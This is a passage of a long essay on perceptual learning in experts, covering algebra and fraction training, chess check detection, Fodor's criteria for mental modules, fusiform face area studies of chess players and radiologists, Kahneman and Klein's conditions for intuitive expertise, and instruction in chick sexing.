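In the experiment with 30 students, some had to recognise terms moving only from left to right, while others saw terms moving in both directions. The second group took longer to complete the training, which is hard to explain if students were using purely abstract rules. The equations x − 4 = 8 and 8 = x − 4 are mathematically the same, and teachers don't present them as different, so the added difficulty must come from their layout. Students could still have been using a rule if they had learned a crude one, such as "move the number to the right and change its sign".

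Bufford and colleagues tried more directly to separate perception from the use of rules. They gave 51 undergraduates a task in which the rules of algebra were no help. Two equations appeared side by side for 0.2 to 1.6 seconds, and the students had to say whether they were identical. For example, 13 + 27 = 5m might appear beside 13 = 27 + 5m. About half the students then used the algebra program, for 30 minutes on average, while the others went home. Everyone repeated the comparison task the next day.

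The trained students improved more than the others when the equations were visible for 948 milliseconds, but the groups did not differ reliably at the other durations. The benefit appeared mainly in students who had scored below the median on a short algebra test beforehand. Among the stronger students, those who used the program improved no more than those who did not. Bufford and colleagues had predicted this, since students who already read equations well have less to learn. But the weaker half included only 11 trained students, and a benefit at one duration out of five could be partly luck.

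Another problem is that the untrained students had seen no equations between the two tests, so the trained students might have improved only because equations had become more familiar. A follow-up, *Perceptual Learning in Mathematics Produces Durable Encoding Improvements*, showed the comparison group the same equations in a task that did not require recognising structure. The trained group still improved more. This is the best evidence that the program changes how people take in equations, because neither exposure nor faster use of algebraic rules explains the difference well.

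Better perception may not explain why the school students solved equations twice as fast. Bufford and colleagues tested equation solving only before the training, so they could not check whether the students who became better at comparing equations also became better at solving them. Researchers could test this explanation by giving one group the recognition training while another spends the same amount of time solving ordinary equations, then testing both groups on solving speed and the comparison task. If faster use of rules explains the gain, ordinary practice should improve solving speed as much as the recognition training does.

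### Trials in classrooms

Kellman and colleagues did use a comparison group when they applied the method to fractions. They chose a distinction that many students miss, between problems where they must find the whole and problems where they must find a part. If some cats caught 5/7 of the mice in a neighbourhood, and that was 70 mice, there were 98 mice in all. If 5/7 of 70 computer mice are blue, 50 are blue. Both problems use the same numbers, and students who got two such problems with similar stories often complained that the teacher had set the same one twice.

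In this experiment, 76 seventh-graders had 16 lessons on fractions. Kellman and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to use a training program as well. On each trial, a student matched a problem in one form, such as a story, to the same problem in another form, such as a diagram of a strip divided into equal parts. As in the algebra program, the students did not have to calculate anything. One group began with fractions with 1 on top, such as 1/5, and later moved to others, while another group saw both kinds from the start.

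The table gives the scores on open-ended word problems, which were only one part of the test.

| | Before | Straight after | Nine weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons only | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Lessons and training, simple fractions first | 30% | 57% | 48% |
| Lessons and training, mixed from the start | 28% | 57% | 55% |

Judging from the statistics that Kellman and colleagues report, the mixed group gained nearly 0.9 standard deviations more on the test as a whole than the lessons-only group, both straight after the training and nine weeks later. That is a very large effect for a classroom experiment. The students who had started with simple fractions also did better than the lessons-only group at first, but after nine weeks their advantage was no longer reliable.

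The two trained groups had up to 13 extra sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, while the others had no further practice. The experiment therefore shows that lessons followed by this training work better than the same lessons alone, but not whether the training works better than spending the extra time on ordinary fraction problems.

A much larger trial could have answered that. According to its record of *Perceptual Learning Technology in Mathematics Education* (2012), the Institute of Education Sciences funded the five-year project with nearly $2 million. Kellman and Massey's team planned to recruit 30 teachers who each taught two similar sixth-grade classes, and to choose at random which class would use the programs. A second set of classes the following year would bring the total to about 3,000 students. The programs would replace other activities, so that both classes spent the same time on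 mathematics. The project ended in 2017, but none of the publication titles listed in the record indicates the trial's results.

Other researchers have tested Graspable Math, a tool based on similar ideas that lets students pick up and move symbols on a screen. The game *From Here to There!* uses it to teach students to turn one expression into an equivalent one. In autumn 2019, researchers randomly assigned 475 middle-school students to play the game or to work through online problem sets with hints and feedback, for four half-hour sessions. Both groups improved, but the students who played the game did better on the final test of equivalence. This comparison is fairer than the one in the fractions study, because both groups practised for the same time. But the game differs from problem sets in many ways, and students may have learned more because they could move the symbols or because they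 enjoyed the game more.

A separate measure of perception could help show why the game works. *Data from the Efficacy Study of From Here to There!* describes one used in another study of the game. Students had to recognise equivalent expressions as quickly as possible, some of which had spacing that conflicted with the order of operations. If the game works by training perception, the students who improve most on this test should also improve most in algebra.

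Teachers could also use spacing as an aid, by printing 7×6 + 4 with the multiplication close together. *Data from the Effects of Congruent and Incongruent Perceptual Cues* points out that most research on spacing and colour has measured only how well students do at the time, not whether they learn or remember more as a result. Students who come to depend on helpful spacing might even do worse later on equations without it.

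### From fluency to new mathematics

Kellman and colleagues argue that fluency matters because each topic in mathematics builds on earlier ones. A student who has to stop and work out what a fraction means will fall behind when fractions appear in a chemistry problem. For many purposes, they say, knowing something too slowly is as bad as not knowing it. Bryan and Harter reasoned the same way about the telegraph operators.

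But students can also become fluent in the wrong thing. Many algebra students read the equals sign as an instruction to write the answer, instead of as a statement that two sides are equal. Kellman and colleagues suggest that this may come partly from perceptual learning, because students have seen so many sums with the working on the left and the answer on the right. They have correctly picked up a pattern, but it has nothing to do with what the sign means.

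Mathematics educators stress this meaning too. Cook, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Students' productive use of equivalence transformations*, take it as established that students reason well about transformations only if they are aware that the result is equivalent to what they started with. A student could choose the legal transformation on every trial of the algebra program because it looks right, without thinking about why both sides are still equal. The students in the fractions experiment had 16 lessons on what fractions mean as well as the training, and Kellman and colleagues intend their programs to supplement such lessons.

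Training that links different forms of the same idea may improve understanding more. Silva and Kellman, in *Perceptual Learning in Mathematics*, applied the method to the connection between graphs and equations. Kellman and Massey describe what a student might gain from matching graphs, equations and stories that have the same slope. On a graph, a positive slope is a line that rises from left to right. In a story about heating water, it means the temperature rises over time. A student who grasps what these have in common can work out what a negative slope would mean in an unfamiliar case, such as the relation between interest rates and the number of new businesses.

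Goldstone, Landy and Son (2010), in *The education of perception*, report a similar result in science teaching. Students who had learned a principle from one computer simulation could apply it to another that looked quite different. They think the students had learned to see the first simulation in a certain way and simply saw the second one the same way. If so, trained perception can carry over to new material that shares a structure with the old.

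But new mathematics often comes with new notation, and fluency seems to depend partly on familiar symbols. Kellman and Massey give a complicated equation that simplifies easily, and suggest that readers will find the simplification harder to see when the same equation is written in unfamiliar symbols. Some reading habits may still help. In *How space guides interpretation of a novel mathematical system*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) taught people two invented operations and then had them discover which one to do first, so they could not rely on a rule from school.

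The studies of algebra and fractions tested students on topics they had already been taught. None followed students into a new topic to see whether those with the training learned it faster. They might, because a student who solves x + 4 = 12 in half the time may have more attention left for the next topic.

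## Whether training builds mental modules

The trained skills of chess players, radiologists, pilots and algebra students can resemble abilities that people have without lessons, such as seeing depth or recognising a face. Many psychologists attribute those abilities to mental modules, and long practice might give experts new ones.

The claim that training builds a mental module is stronger than the claim that the expert has a native representation. A module is a particular kind of mental machinery, but the five tests for a native representation concern what a skill does for the person who has it. A skill could therefore pass all five tests without a module producing it.

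### Fodor's marks of a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate with a 1983 book, *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine marks that Fodor expected a module to have. Six of them matter most for trained perception:

- **Fast.** A module usually finishes its work within half a second.
- **Mandatory.** It runs whether or not the person wants it to. English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
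- **Closed to belief.** It uses only its input and its own store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer after a person has measured both and found them equal. Fodor's term for this is "informational encapsulation".
- **Inaccessible to introspection.** People are aware of what a sentence means, but not of the steps by which they got there from the sound.
- **Tied to a brain site.** Dedicated circuits in a particular place do the work.
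- **Innate.** It develops on a roughly fixed schedule, and experience triggers it instead of teaching it.

The other three are a narrow subject matter, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and fairly simple outputs, such as "dog" but not "proton". For Fodor, a system counts as a module if it has most of the nine marks to an appreciable degree, but some marks matter more than others, and being closed to belief is nearly essential.

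The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith disputed that modules must be innate. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she proposed that infants begin with modest biases towards certain kinds of information, and that modules form gradually as the brain specialises, a process she called modularisation. She was writing mainly about children, but if development can produce modules, practice in adulthood might do so too.

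Some evidence suggests that experience shapes even Fodor's standard examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Western adults are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than many non-Western adults, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. However, Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich, who drew attention to these findings, think the findings show experience changing vision only during a critical period of childhood. This would fit the results of Wincza and colleagues' study, in which radiologists had little advantage on this illusion.

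The case for trained modules has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Expert perception has most of the marks of a module.
2. Whatever has most of these marks is a module.
3. Therefore, training builds modules.

If modules must be innate, training cannot build them by definition. It is more useful to set innateness aside and ask how well expert perception meets the other criteria for a module, especially whether it is unaffected by what the expert believes.

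*Modularity in Cognition* argues that the key feature of a module is that it is specialised for a function. By that standard, a chess master's perception is probably a module, and training can probably build one. But calling it a module then adds little to saying that it is specialised for chess.

### Automatic check detection

Much of the evidence on whether expert perception is fast and mandatory comes from experiments on how chess players detect check, an attack on the king by an enemy piece. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) showed people a nine-square board with a king and one or two possible attackers, and asked whether the king was in check. Ten experts took an average of 861 milliseconds to answer, ten intermediate players 1,087 and 20 novices 1,207. The experts answered without moving their eyes on 16% of trials, compared with fewer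 than 2% for the novices.

These times include choosing and pressing a button, so the recognition itself may well happen within Fodor's half second. Brain recordings suggest that it does, since chess expertise alters the brain's electrical response to chess positions within about 240 milliseconds.

Reingold's group also tested whether players examine two possible attackers together or one at a time. Players who examine them one at a time can answer "yes" as soon as they find one giving check, but must examine both before answering "no". Adding a second piece should therefore slow their "no" answers more than their "yes" answers. This happened with novices but not with experts, which suggests that the experts processed both pieces at once.

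In another version, one of the two attackers was red and players had to judge only that piece. This helped novices and intermediate players but not experts, according to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2015). It should help anyone who works piece by piece, because it leaves less to examine. Reingold and Sheridan (2023) add in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* that the piece experts were supposed to ignore interfered with their answers. Experts were slower to say that the red piece was not giving check when the other piece was.

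This resembles the Stroop effect in reading, and the doubts about that effect apply here too. *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) reviewed some 400 studies and found that the automaticity of reading does not adequately explain the effect. The chess experts processed a piece they were trying to ignore, which is good evidence that the skill is hard to switch off, but not that they could never have ignored the piece.

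Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues (2009), in *Playing Chess Unconsciously*, used boards that players could not consciously see. A board with a king and one possible attacker appeared for 20 milliseconds, hidden by patterns of random dots shown before and after it. A second board then appeared for a quarter of a second, and people had to say whether its king was in check. Twelve chess players, mostly of intermediate strength, responded 11 milliseconds faster when the hidden board had the same answer as the visible one. The hidden boards made no difference to 24 novices. Both groups could only guess when asked directly about the hidden boards.

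To recognise a check, a player has to combine what the piece is with where it stands, and some theorists had thought people could combine such features only consciously. Kiesel and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that players have stored the common checking patterns ready-made. The effect disappeared when players had to apply an unfamiliar rule about whether a rook or knight stood on a black or white square, which supports this explanation. Half of the hidden boards never appeared as visible ones, but any regular player would have met such simple positions many times. The experiment therefore shows fast, unconscious recognition of familiar patterns, and provides little evidence about new ones.

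The recognition also depends on what the pieces look like. In the 2023 study, Reingold and Sheridan asked 18 experts and 24 novices to find the one board out of six on which two pieces attacked the king at once. With the usual chess symbols, experts were 1.3 seconds faster than novices. When letters, such as B for bishop, replaced the symbols, the experts' lead fell to 0.8 seconds. The remaining lead came from long looks at a board, and experts no longer had an advantage in quick looks.

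The players knew what the letters meant, but this did not bring back their quick recognition. A module would behave this way because it works only on its own kind of input, but so would an ordinary habit, since chess players have had far more practice with the symbols than with the letters.

### Seeing a board like a face

Face recognition is a standard example of a modular ability, so psychologists have looked for signs that experts process other things the same way. One sign is the composite effect. People see two faces and judge whether the top halves match while ignoring the bottom halves. They do worse when the bottom halves would give the opposite answer, which suggests they cannot help perceiving each face as a whole.

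In *Chess Masters Show a Hallmark of Face Processing With Chess*, Boggan, Bartlett and Krawczyk (2012) gave 27 chess experts a version of this task with chessboards. The experts had as much trouble ignoring part of a board as part of a face. Across experts, recreational players and novices, more skilled players showed a stronger effect for chessboards and a weaker one for faces.

The trade-off suggests that recognising boards and recognising faces compete for the same resources, but a correlation cannot show that learning chess changed how anyone sees faces. Practice with patterns also does not always produce the effect. Other researchers did not find it in an experiment with 96 people using artificial checkerboard patterns, although people have far less experience with such patterns than masters have with chess.

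If the two skills do share a process, that counts against a separate chess module. It would mean that chess players had learned to use an existing way of seeing things as wholes.

### Closed to introspection and belief

Expert perception is largely inaccessible to introspection. Kiesel's players did not know that the hidden boards had influenced them, and radiologists can sense that a mammogram is abnormal after half a second without knowing where the problem is. But this is weak evidence for a module, because much of ordinary memory is just as hard to introspect on, and most people don't know how they retrieve a friend's name.

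The more important mark of a module is encapsulation, which means that the process cannot use what the person knows or believes. It is easy to confuse with being mandatory, which means that the process runs regardless of what the person wants. When chess players look for a better move and their eyes keep returning to the familiar one, this mainly shows that the process is mandatory.

The algebra experiments come closer to testing the influence of belief. Misleading spacing still affected students who had noticed it, but the effect shrank with practice, so what they were learning could change it at least somewhat. Belief does much less to change pilots' illusions of banking, but those illusions come from the inner ear, which is not a product of training.

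A more direct test would give experts true information that conflicts with their first impression. For example, a researcher could tell radiologists that a suspicious-looking mammogram came from a healthy woman, then see whether their half-second ratings changed. If the image still looked abnormal to radiologists who believed what they were told, that would be much better evidence of a module than a Stroop effect is.

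It is also hard to say which knowledge would lie outside a chess module. Fodor allows a module to have its own database. A module for understanding English, for example, would contain English grammar. A defender of trained modules could say that a master's store of chunks is such a database. But in template theory, the larger chunks are linked to openings, plans and likely moves. If recognition draws on all of this, the supposed module contains most of what the master knows about chess, and the claim that it is closed to other knowledge becomes almost trivial.

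Even innate systems may not be fully closed to outside knowledge. In one experiment, a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". Listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence was about an axle and "peel" if it was about an orange, so they apparently used the sentence's meaning to hear the word. If this disqualifies speech perception as a module, Fodor's standard may be too strict for any trained skill to meet, and failing it would not show that trained perception differs from the innate kind.

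### The fusiform face area

The fusiform face area is a region on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to everyday objects. People with damage to it can lose the ability to recognise faces. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher argues that it is a module for perceiving faces. Isabel Gauthier argues that it serves visual expertise in general and responds to faces because almost everyone is an expert at recognising them.

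In *Holistic processing only?*, Kok, Sorger and colleagues (2021) summarise the main evidence for Gauthier's view. Gauthier's group trained people to recognise "greebles", invented objects that look much alike, and the right fusiform face area became more active as people improved. The researchers then tested 11 car experts and eight bird experts, and the area responded more strongly to the category each person knew well. Later research found that people with damage to the area were worse at recognising cars by sight than their knowledge of cars would predict.

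Kanwisher and her colleagues reply that greebles, birds and cars have face-like features, which could activate a true face module. Chessboards and X-rays are useful test cases because neither looks like a face.

Bilalić (2013), in *Fusiform Face Area in Chess Expertise*, scanned 12 chess experts and 14 novices while they looked at faces, single chess pieces and whole positions. The fusiform face area responded more strongly to whole positions in experts than in novices, but its response to single pieces did not differ between the groups. In a second study, eight experts and eight novices viewed boards with just two pieces. The area's response again did not differ between the groups, even when they had to judge whether one piece was giving check.

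Bilalić took this as support for Gauthier but disagreed about what the area does. Gauthier had proposed that it distinguishes individual members of a category, such as one bird from another. Bilalić argued that it helps to organise many parts into a whole, which would also explain why chess positions and faces might compete.

The evidence is too weak to settle the dispute. The difference for whole positions narrowly passed the usual statistical threshold, and as Bilalić admits, groups this small could easily miss a real difference for single pieces. In both groups, faces also activated the area more than chess did, as Kanwisher would expect.

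Studies of radiologists are similarly mixed. *The Faces in Radiological Images* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2014) found that activity in the fusiform face area distinguished X-rays from other images better in experienced radiologists than in medical students. Kok and colleagues compared 17 trainee radiologists with 11 people who had no medical training. Everyone diagnosed 66 X-rays after seeing each for two seconds, and later checked their answers during a ten-second view. The trainees showed more activity than the others mainly during the two-second views, when they had little time to search.

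This would fit the idea that the area contributes to a first impression of the whole image, but Kok and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The longer views always came second, so the response might have weakened because the trainees had already seen the images. Activity in the area also did not predict the trainees' accuracy, although Harley, Pope and colleagues had found such a link in an earlier study, *Engagement of fusiform cortex and disengagement of lateral occipital cortex*.

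Expertise also affects many other parts of the brain. Bilalić (2010) linked chess pattern recognition to the collateral sulci, two grooves near the fusiform area. *The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception* reports differences between experts and novices in a region towards the back and side of the brain. A review, *Beyond perceptual expertise*, describes activity well outside the visual areas and attributes it partly to attention and prior knowledge. Experts may pay more attention to the things they know about, which could raise activity in the fusiform area without any change in how it works.

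This evidence doesn't point to a brain region devoted to chess or X-rays. If Gauthier is right, experts in many fields use the same region that people use to recognize faces. If Kanwisher is right, that region is specialized for faces, and chess expertise must depend mainly on something else. On either view, chess expertise doesn't meet Fodor's criterion of having dedicated circuits in one place.

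### Reading, Pokémon and reused cortex

Reading is a better candidate for a trained skill with its own brain region. In literate people, an area on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to text, and it lies in nearly the same place whether they read an alphabet or Chinese characters. People invented writing only a few thousand years ago, too recently for evolution to have produced a reading area.

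The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this as neuronal recycling, in which learning to read takes over cortex that evolved for recognising objects. This cortex happens to suit reading because it already handles fine detail and the shapes that lines make where they meet. Dehaene and colleagues compared 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. Literacy increased the region's response to text, even in those who had learned as adults, and slightly reduced the response to faces at the same spot.

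The results suggest that adults can acquire a specialised region, but that what they can acquire depends on the cortex available. This view lies between Kanwisher's and Gauthier's. Learning can produce real specialisation, as Karmiloff-Smith proposed, but only from something that already does a similar job.

A study of Pokémon players illustrates the same point. Jesse Gomez, Michael Barnett and Kalanit Grill-Spector scanned 11 adults who had played the game intensively from early childhood and 11 who had not. The game required players to tell apart hundreds of small cartoon characters, and the experienced players showed a distinctive response to these characters in a similar place in each brain. The researchers attributed the location to the way the children had held the small screen, which kept the images in the centre of their vision. Because the players had started so young, the study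 does not show that an adult beginner could develop the same response.

Chai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Charting Early Brain Plasticity in Radiological Training*, studied adults as they learned. They recruited 43 new radiology interns and obtained usable brain scans from 41 of them before and after four weeks in an X-ray department. Each intern read between 600 and 840 cases. On a test of finding lung nodules, their average score rose from 0.61 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and their decisions became about a third faster.

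The scans measured brain activity at rest. A computer program picked out the 14 regions, out of 246, whose activity best distinguished scans taken before training from those taken after. These included regions involved in vision, memory, attention and decision-making, but not the fusiform gyrus. If the interns were developing a module, the scans did not yet show it as a single specialised site.

Even the broader claim that training reorganised their brains is uncertain. The interns saw the same 100 test images both times, and there was no untrained group for comparison. The program correctly labelled 82% of the scans it had not seen: 89% of those from after training and 50% of those from before. These percentages are possible only if nine out of every eleven test scans came from after training, so a program that always answered "after" would have done just as well.

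### Perception, attention or judgement

The argument for trained modules also assumes that training changes perception itself. An expert might instead see the same way a novice does but look in better places or draw better conclusions.

Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a person's beliefs and desires cannot directly alter the early stages of vision. On this view, training can change where people direct their attention before these stages and how they interpret the results afterwards. Connolly gives a similar account of the pine-spotter, who has learned which features to attend to. Dustin Stokes disagrees and argues that expertise is both perceptual and cognitive. If so, medical training would improve both what a radiologist sees and what they conclude.

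Chudnoff (2019), in *Two Kinds of Cognitive Expertise*, clarifies the distinction with the example of a straight stick in water. The stick looks bent even to someone who judges it to be straight, so how a thing looks can differ from what a person believes about it. Chudnoff treats a radiologist's first impression as a way the image looks. On the rival view, the impression is just a very fast judgement.

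People's descriptions of what they see are not enough to decide between these views. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target said it was further away than people who had thrown a light ball did. When researchers repeated the experiment and told people to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared. The people in the first experiment had probably said the target was further away because it was harder to hit, not because it looked further away.

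Some of the chess experiments avoid this problem because they do not rely on descriptions. Kiesel's players could not have made a deliberate judgement about boards they did not know they had seen. Attention is harder to rule out, but the boards were shown for only 20 milliseconds, which is far too short to look from one piece to another.

Reingold and colleagues' experiment on visual span used a task that required no knowledge of chess. Thirty-two people had to find the one piece on a chessboard that kept changing into another piece, while they could make out only the pieces near where they were looking. By varying the size of this window, the researchers measured how much of the board each person used at a glance. The eight experts used a much larger area than anyone else on positions from real games, but were no better than novices on shuffled boards.

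Experts may have done this by spreading their attention more widely on real boards. But they must first have recognized the arrangement of pieces as familiar, and that recognition would itself be a trained form of perception. Practice probably changes both how chess players perceive a position and how they distribute their attention.

The question is more open for radiology and algebra. A radiologist who detects an abnormal texture in half a second may see it differently from a novice, or may see it the same way but have learned what it means. The algebra students became better at comparing equations at a glance, which is limited evidence that their perception changed.

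### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon extended chunking theory's account of chess intuition to all intuition, which he argued is nothing more than recognition. A familiar cue in a situation brings stored information to mind, and this information provides the answer. If Simon is right, intuition requires a great deal of experience but no special faculty.

Intuition in this sense extends well beyond perception. Chudnoff describes how physics experts sort problems by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy, while novices sort them by surface features, such as whether there is a slope. An expert nurse may recognise what is wrong with a patient without deliberately working through temperature, pulse and blood pressure. Chudnoff calls these intellectual impressions. As in perception, the answer simply seems right, but the pattern is too abstract to see. Multiplying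 large numbers in one's head is different because it requires choosing and carrying out a series of steps.

Memory alone can produce all the features that make such intuitions look like the work of a module. They come quickly and involuntarily, and the expert often cannot explain them. The answers in a multiplication table come to mind in the same way, and memory is enough to explain that.

The main reason to doubt that intuitions come from modules is that intuitions can draw on almost anything the expert knows. A nurse who learns that a patient has just run up the stairs, for example, may immediately stop finding a fast pulse worrying. The Müller-Lyer lines, by contrast, still look unequal whatever a person learns about them. Fodor argued similarly that no module could form beliefs, because any piece of knowledge might turn out to be relevant, even a fact about botany to a question in astronomy.

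Intuitions can also be much richer than the outputs Fodor expected of a module, which were simple categories like "dog" rather than theoretical ones like "proton". A diagnosis or a plan of attack is closer to "proton". An intuition can therefore be module-like without coming from a module, even if visual modules supply some of the information it uses.

The argument for trained modules therefore fails as it stands. Expert perception is often fast, hard to switch off and inaccessible to introspection, but there is little evidence that it is unaffected by the expert's beliefs or, apart from reading, that it has its own brain area. Karmiloff-Smith could still be right that modules form through development, with reading as the best example. But a large store of patterns and quick access to it can explain most of what experts gain from practice.

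### The five tests in four fields

A skill can count as a native representation without being a module. The table applies the five tests to the four fields, using the evidence from this and earlier experiments. For flying, it covers reading the instrument panel rather than the sense of balance, which is innate.

| | Chess | Radiology | Flying | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available at a glance | Yes, for familiar patterns | Partly: half a second is enough to suspect cancer, but often not to find it | Mostly: experts need only brief looks | Partly: trained students still took about 12 seconds to solve a simple equation |
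| Costs little attention | Doubtful: a second task greatly reduces recall of positions | Not directly tested | Not directly tested | Not directly tested |
| Hard to switch off | Yes: experts process pieces they try to ignore | Probably: a nodule draws attention during an unrelated task | Little evidence | Yes for grouping by spacing, less clear for grouping by the rules |
| Applies to new cases | Yes, if they resemble real games | Yes: radiologists can judge new patients' images | Yes, on the same kind of panel | Yes, but probably less well with unfamiliar symbols |
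| Supplies units for thought | Yes: a pattern suggests moves | Weakly, unless the impression includes a location | Yes: for example, "climbing turn" | Probably: b × c can be moved as one unit |

Chess comes closest to reading, which passes all five tests with some reservations. Chess is weakest on the attention test, and nobody yet knows whether the other three fields share this weakness. Researchers could test this by giving experts a second task, such as remembering a list of digits, while they judge briefly shown X-rays, instrument panels or equations. If the experts did almost as well as they do without the second task, the case for a native representation would be much stronger.

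## Where human acquisition stops

Even the best chess players still have to calculate and make mistakes. At some point, more practice stops giving them useful new ways of seeing the board. That point is hard to identify because someone who has stopped improving may only be on a temporary plateau, as the pilots in the instrument experiment may have been.

Learning can stop for at least six reasons:

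- The field may contain no regularities to learn, or too little feedback to learn them from.
- A useful feature may exist, but nobody has found it or told the learner about it.
- What people learn may not carry over to new places, materials or tasks.
- The learner may have started too late in life.
- A career may contain too few examples.
- The task may require holding more in working memory (the small store of information a person is using at the moment) than it has room for.

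A good teacher could quickly remove some of these limits, but others may be permanent. The false sense of banking that pilots cannot get rid of is a separate problem, because it involves losing an old representation rather than gaining a new one.

### Fields with little to learn

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman had long shown how often professional judgement goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, and from it they derive two conditions for acquiring it. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning things a person could notice that are stably related to what happens next. People must also have a chance to learn these cues through long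 practice with quick, clear feedback.

An environment can meet the first condition and still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn to recognise favourable bets.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau listed occupations where experienced people perform well and others where they perform poorly. Chess masters, test pilots, mathematicians and livestock judges are on the first list. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts are on the second. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both, because their skill depends on the task. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

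Long-term political forecasting is Kahneman and Klein's main example of a field with nothing to learn. Philip Tetlock studied highly educated experts for 15 years and found they predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. But long-term forecasters also wait years for feedback, so they might fail even if there were something to learn.

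Some fields contain weak regularities that people use badly. Kahneman and Klein describe an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical procedure. The mechanical judgements were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. A formula can detect a weak cue in a large set of records and applies it the same way every time.

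A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg shows the value of consistency most clearly. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a separate formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. The formulas contained no knowledge beyond what the clinicians' judgements revealed, so the clinicians must have lost accuracy by applying their knowledge inconsistently. The radiologists who often disagreed with their own earlier half-second ratings may have the same problem.

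People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. The patients did fall ill, because the doctor did not wash between examinations and was infecting them.

Confidence is an unreliable sign of learning. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out, but his assessments barely predicted their performance at the training school.

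Neither teaching nor time can help when there is no regularity to learn, but better records could help when feedback is missing or late. For example, radiologists could practise on old mammograms from women whose later health is known, much as Raat and colleagues' novices did.

### Features nobody has pointed out

For centuries, poultry farmers could not tell male chicks from female ones until about a month after hatching, when features such as the rooster's comb appear. In the late 1920s, Japanese researchers found that a day-old chick's sex is visible in a bump the size of a pinhead inside the cloaca, the opening under its tail. By 1934 the United States had schools for chick sexers. Human vision had always been good enough to tell the chicks apart.

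Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked how much of the skill of chick sexing a teacher could explain. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers say they have no idea how they decide in many cases. Biederman had looked at a well-known set of photographs on and off for almost two decades without seeing the difference between males and females.

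The researchers interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked Carlson to circle the important part of each photograph. They compared the circled areas and found that the bump was rounded outwards in males and flat or curved inwards in females. Carlson agreed when they showed sketches of this contrast.

In the experiment, 36 students and university staff judged 18 of these photographs, half of which showed males. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for. Everyone judged the photographs again in a different order. Five professionals also took the test.

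| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The instructions also changed which photographs the novices got wrong. Before the novices read them, their scores on individual photographs correlated only weakly with the professionals' (.21). Afterwards the correlation was .82, so both groups were finding the same photographs hard.

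A minute of reading did not turn the novices into chick sexers. They had learned nothing about handling chicks, and the test used photographs, mostly of rare and difficult types. None of the professionals had ever worked from pictures, and all five misjudged one female whose bump looked rounded only because of the camera angle. With a live chick, a sexer can press the bump to see its shape better. The experiment shows that people can learn the main visual feature almost at once if someone tells them what it is. None of the professionals remembered seeing a diagram of it during training.

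Klein's colleagues found something similar among nurses in a unit for newborn babies. The nurses could often tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but could not at first explain how. The researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they described. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers turned the list into a course for new nurses.

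Not every kind of advice helps this much. Tips about landmarks, for example, made no reliable difference in Kellman and Kaiser's small chart experiment. Biederman and Shiffrar think instructions work best when they give the location of a simple contrast in shape that is visible from almost any angle. In their other example, a set of army training pictures included seven tanks, and only the Warsaw Pact models had a turret with a completely rounded rear.

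Some categories may have no such feature, in which case learners must compare many examples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests placing easily confused examples side by side and starting with easy examples and exaggerated versions.

Better teaching can therefore raise this ceiling a long way, but only after the feature has been found. Interviewing experts can uncover features that at least one of them already uses, but a feature that no expert uses has to be found another way, such as by a machine analyzing the data.

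### Learning that stays where it was trained

People who practise telling apart lines of slightly different tilt in one part of their field of view often lose the benefit when the lines appear elsewhere. *The N2pc Is Increased by Perceptual Learning* cites a 1995 study in which the improvement did not extend to a spot 2.5 degrees away, a little more than a thumb's width at arm's length. *Asymmetric transfer between the learning of the complex stimulus* gives similar examples for tilt and for faces, including one in which people who had practised judging one facial expression improved only on that expression.

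Researchers long took this as evidence that practice changes the earliest visual areas of the cortex, where each cell responds to a small part of the scene and a narrow range of tilts. If so, the limit would come from the brain's structure, and people would have to relearn everything for each part of the visual field.

Double training has weakened that argument. Typically, people practise one task at one location and a second task at another, and afterwards they are also better at the first task at the second location. *Perceptual learning at a conceptual level* reports that newer training methods have produced complete transfer across both location and orientation. In their review of recent work, *Advances in perceptual learning*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that specificity may depend on the training rather than being a fixed property of perceptual learning.

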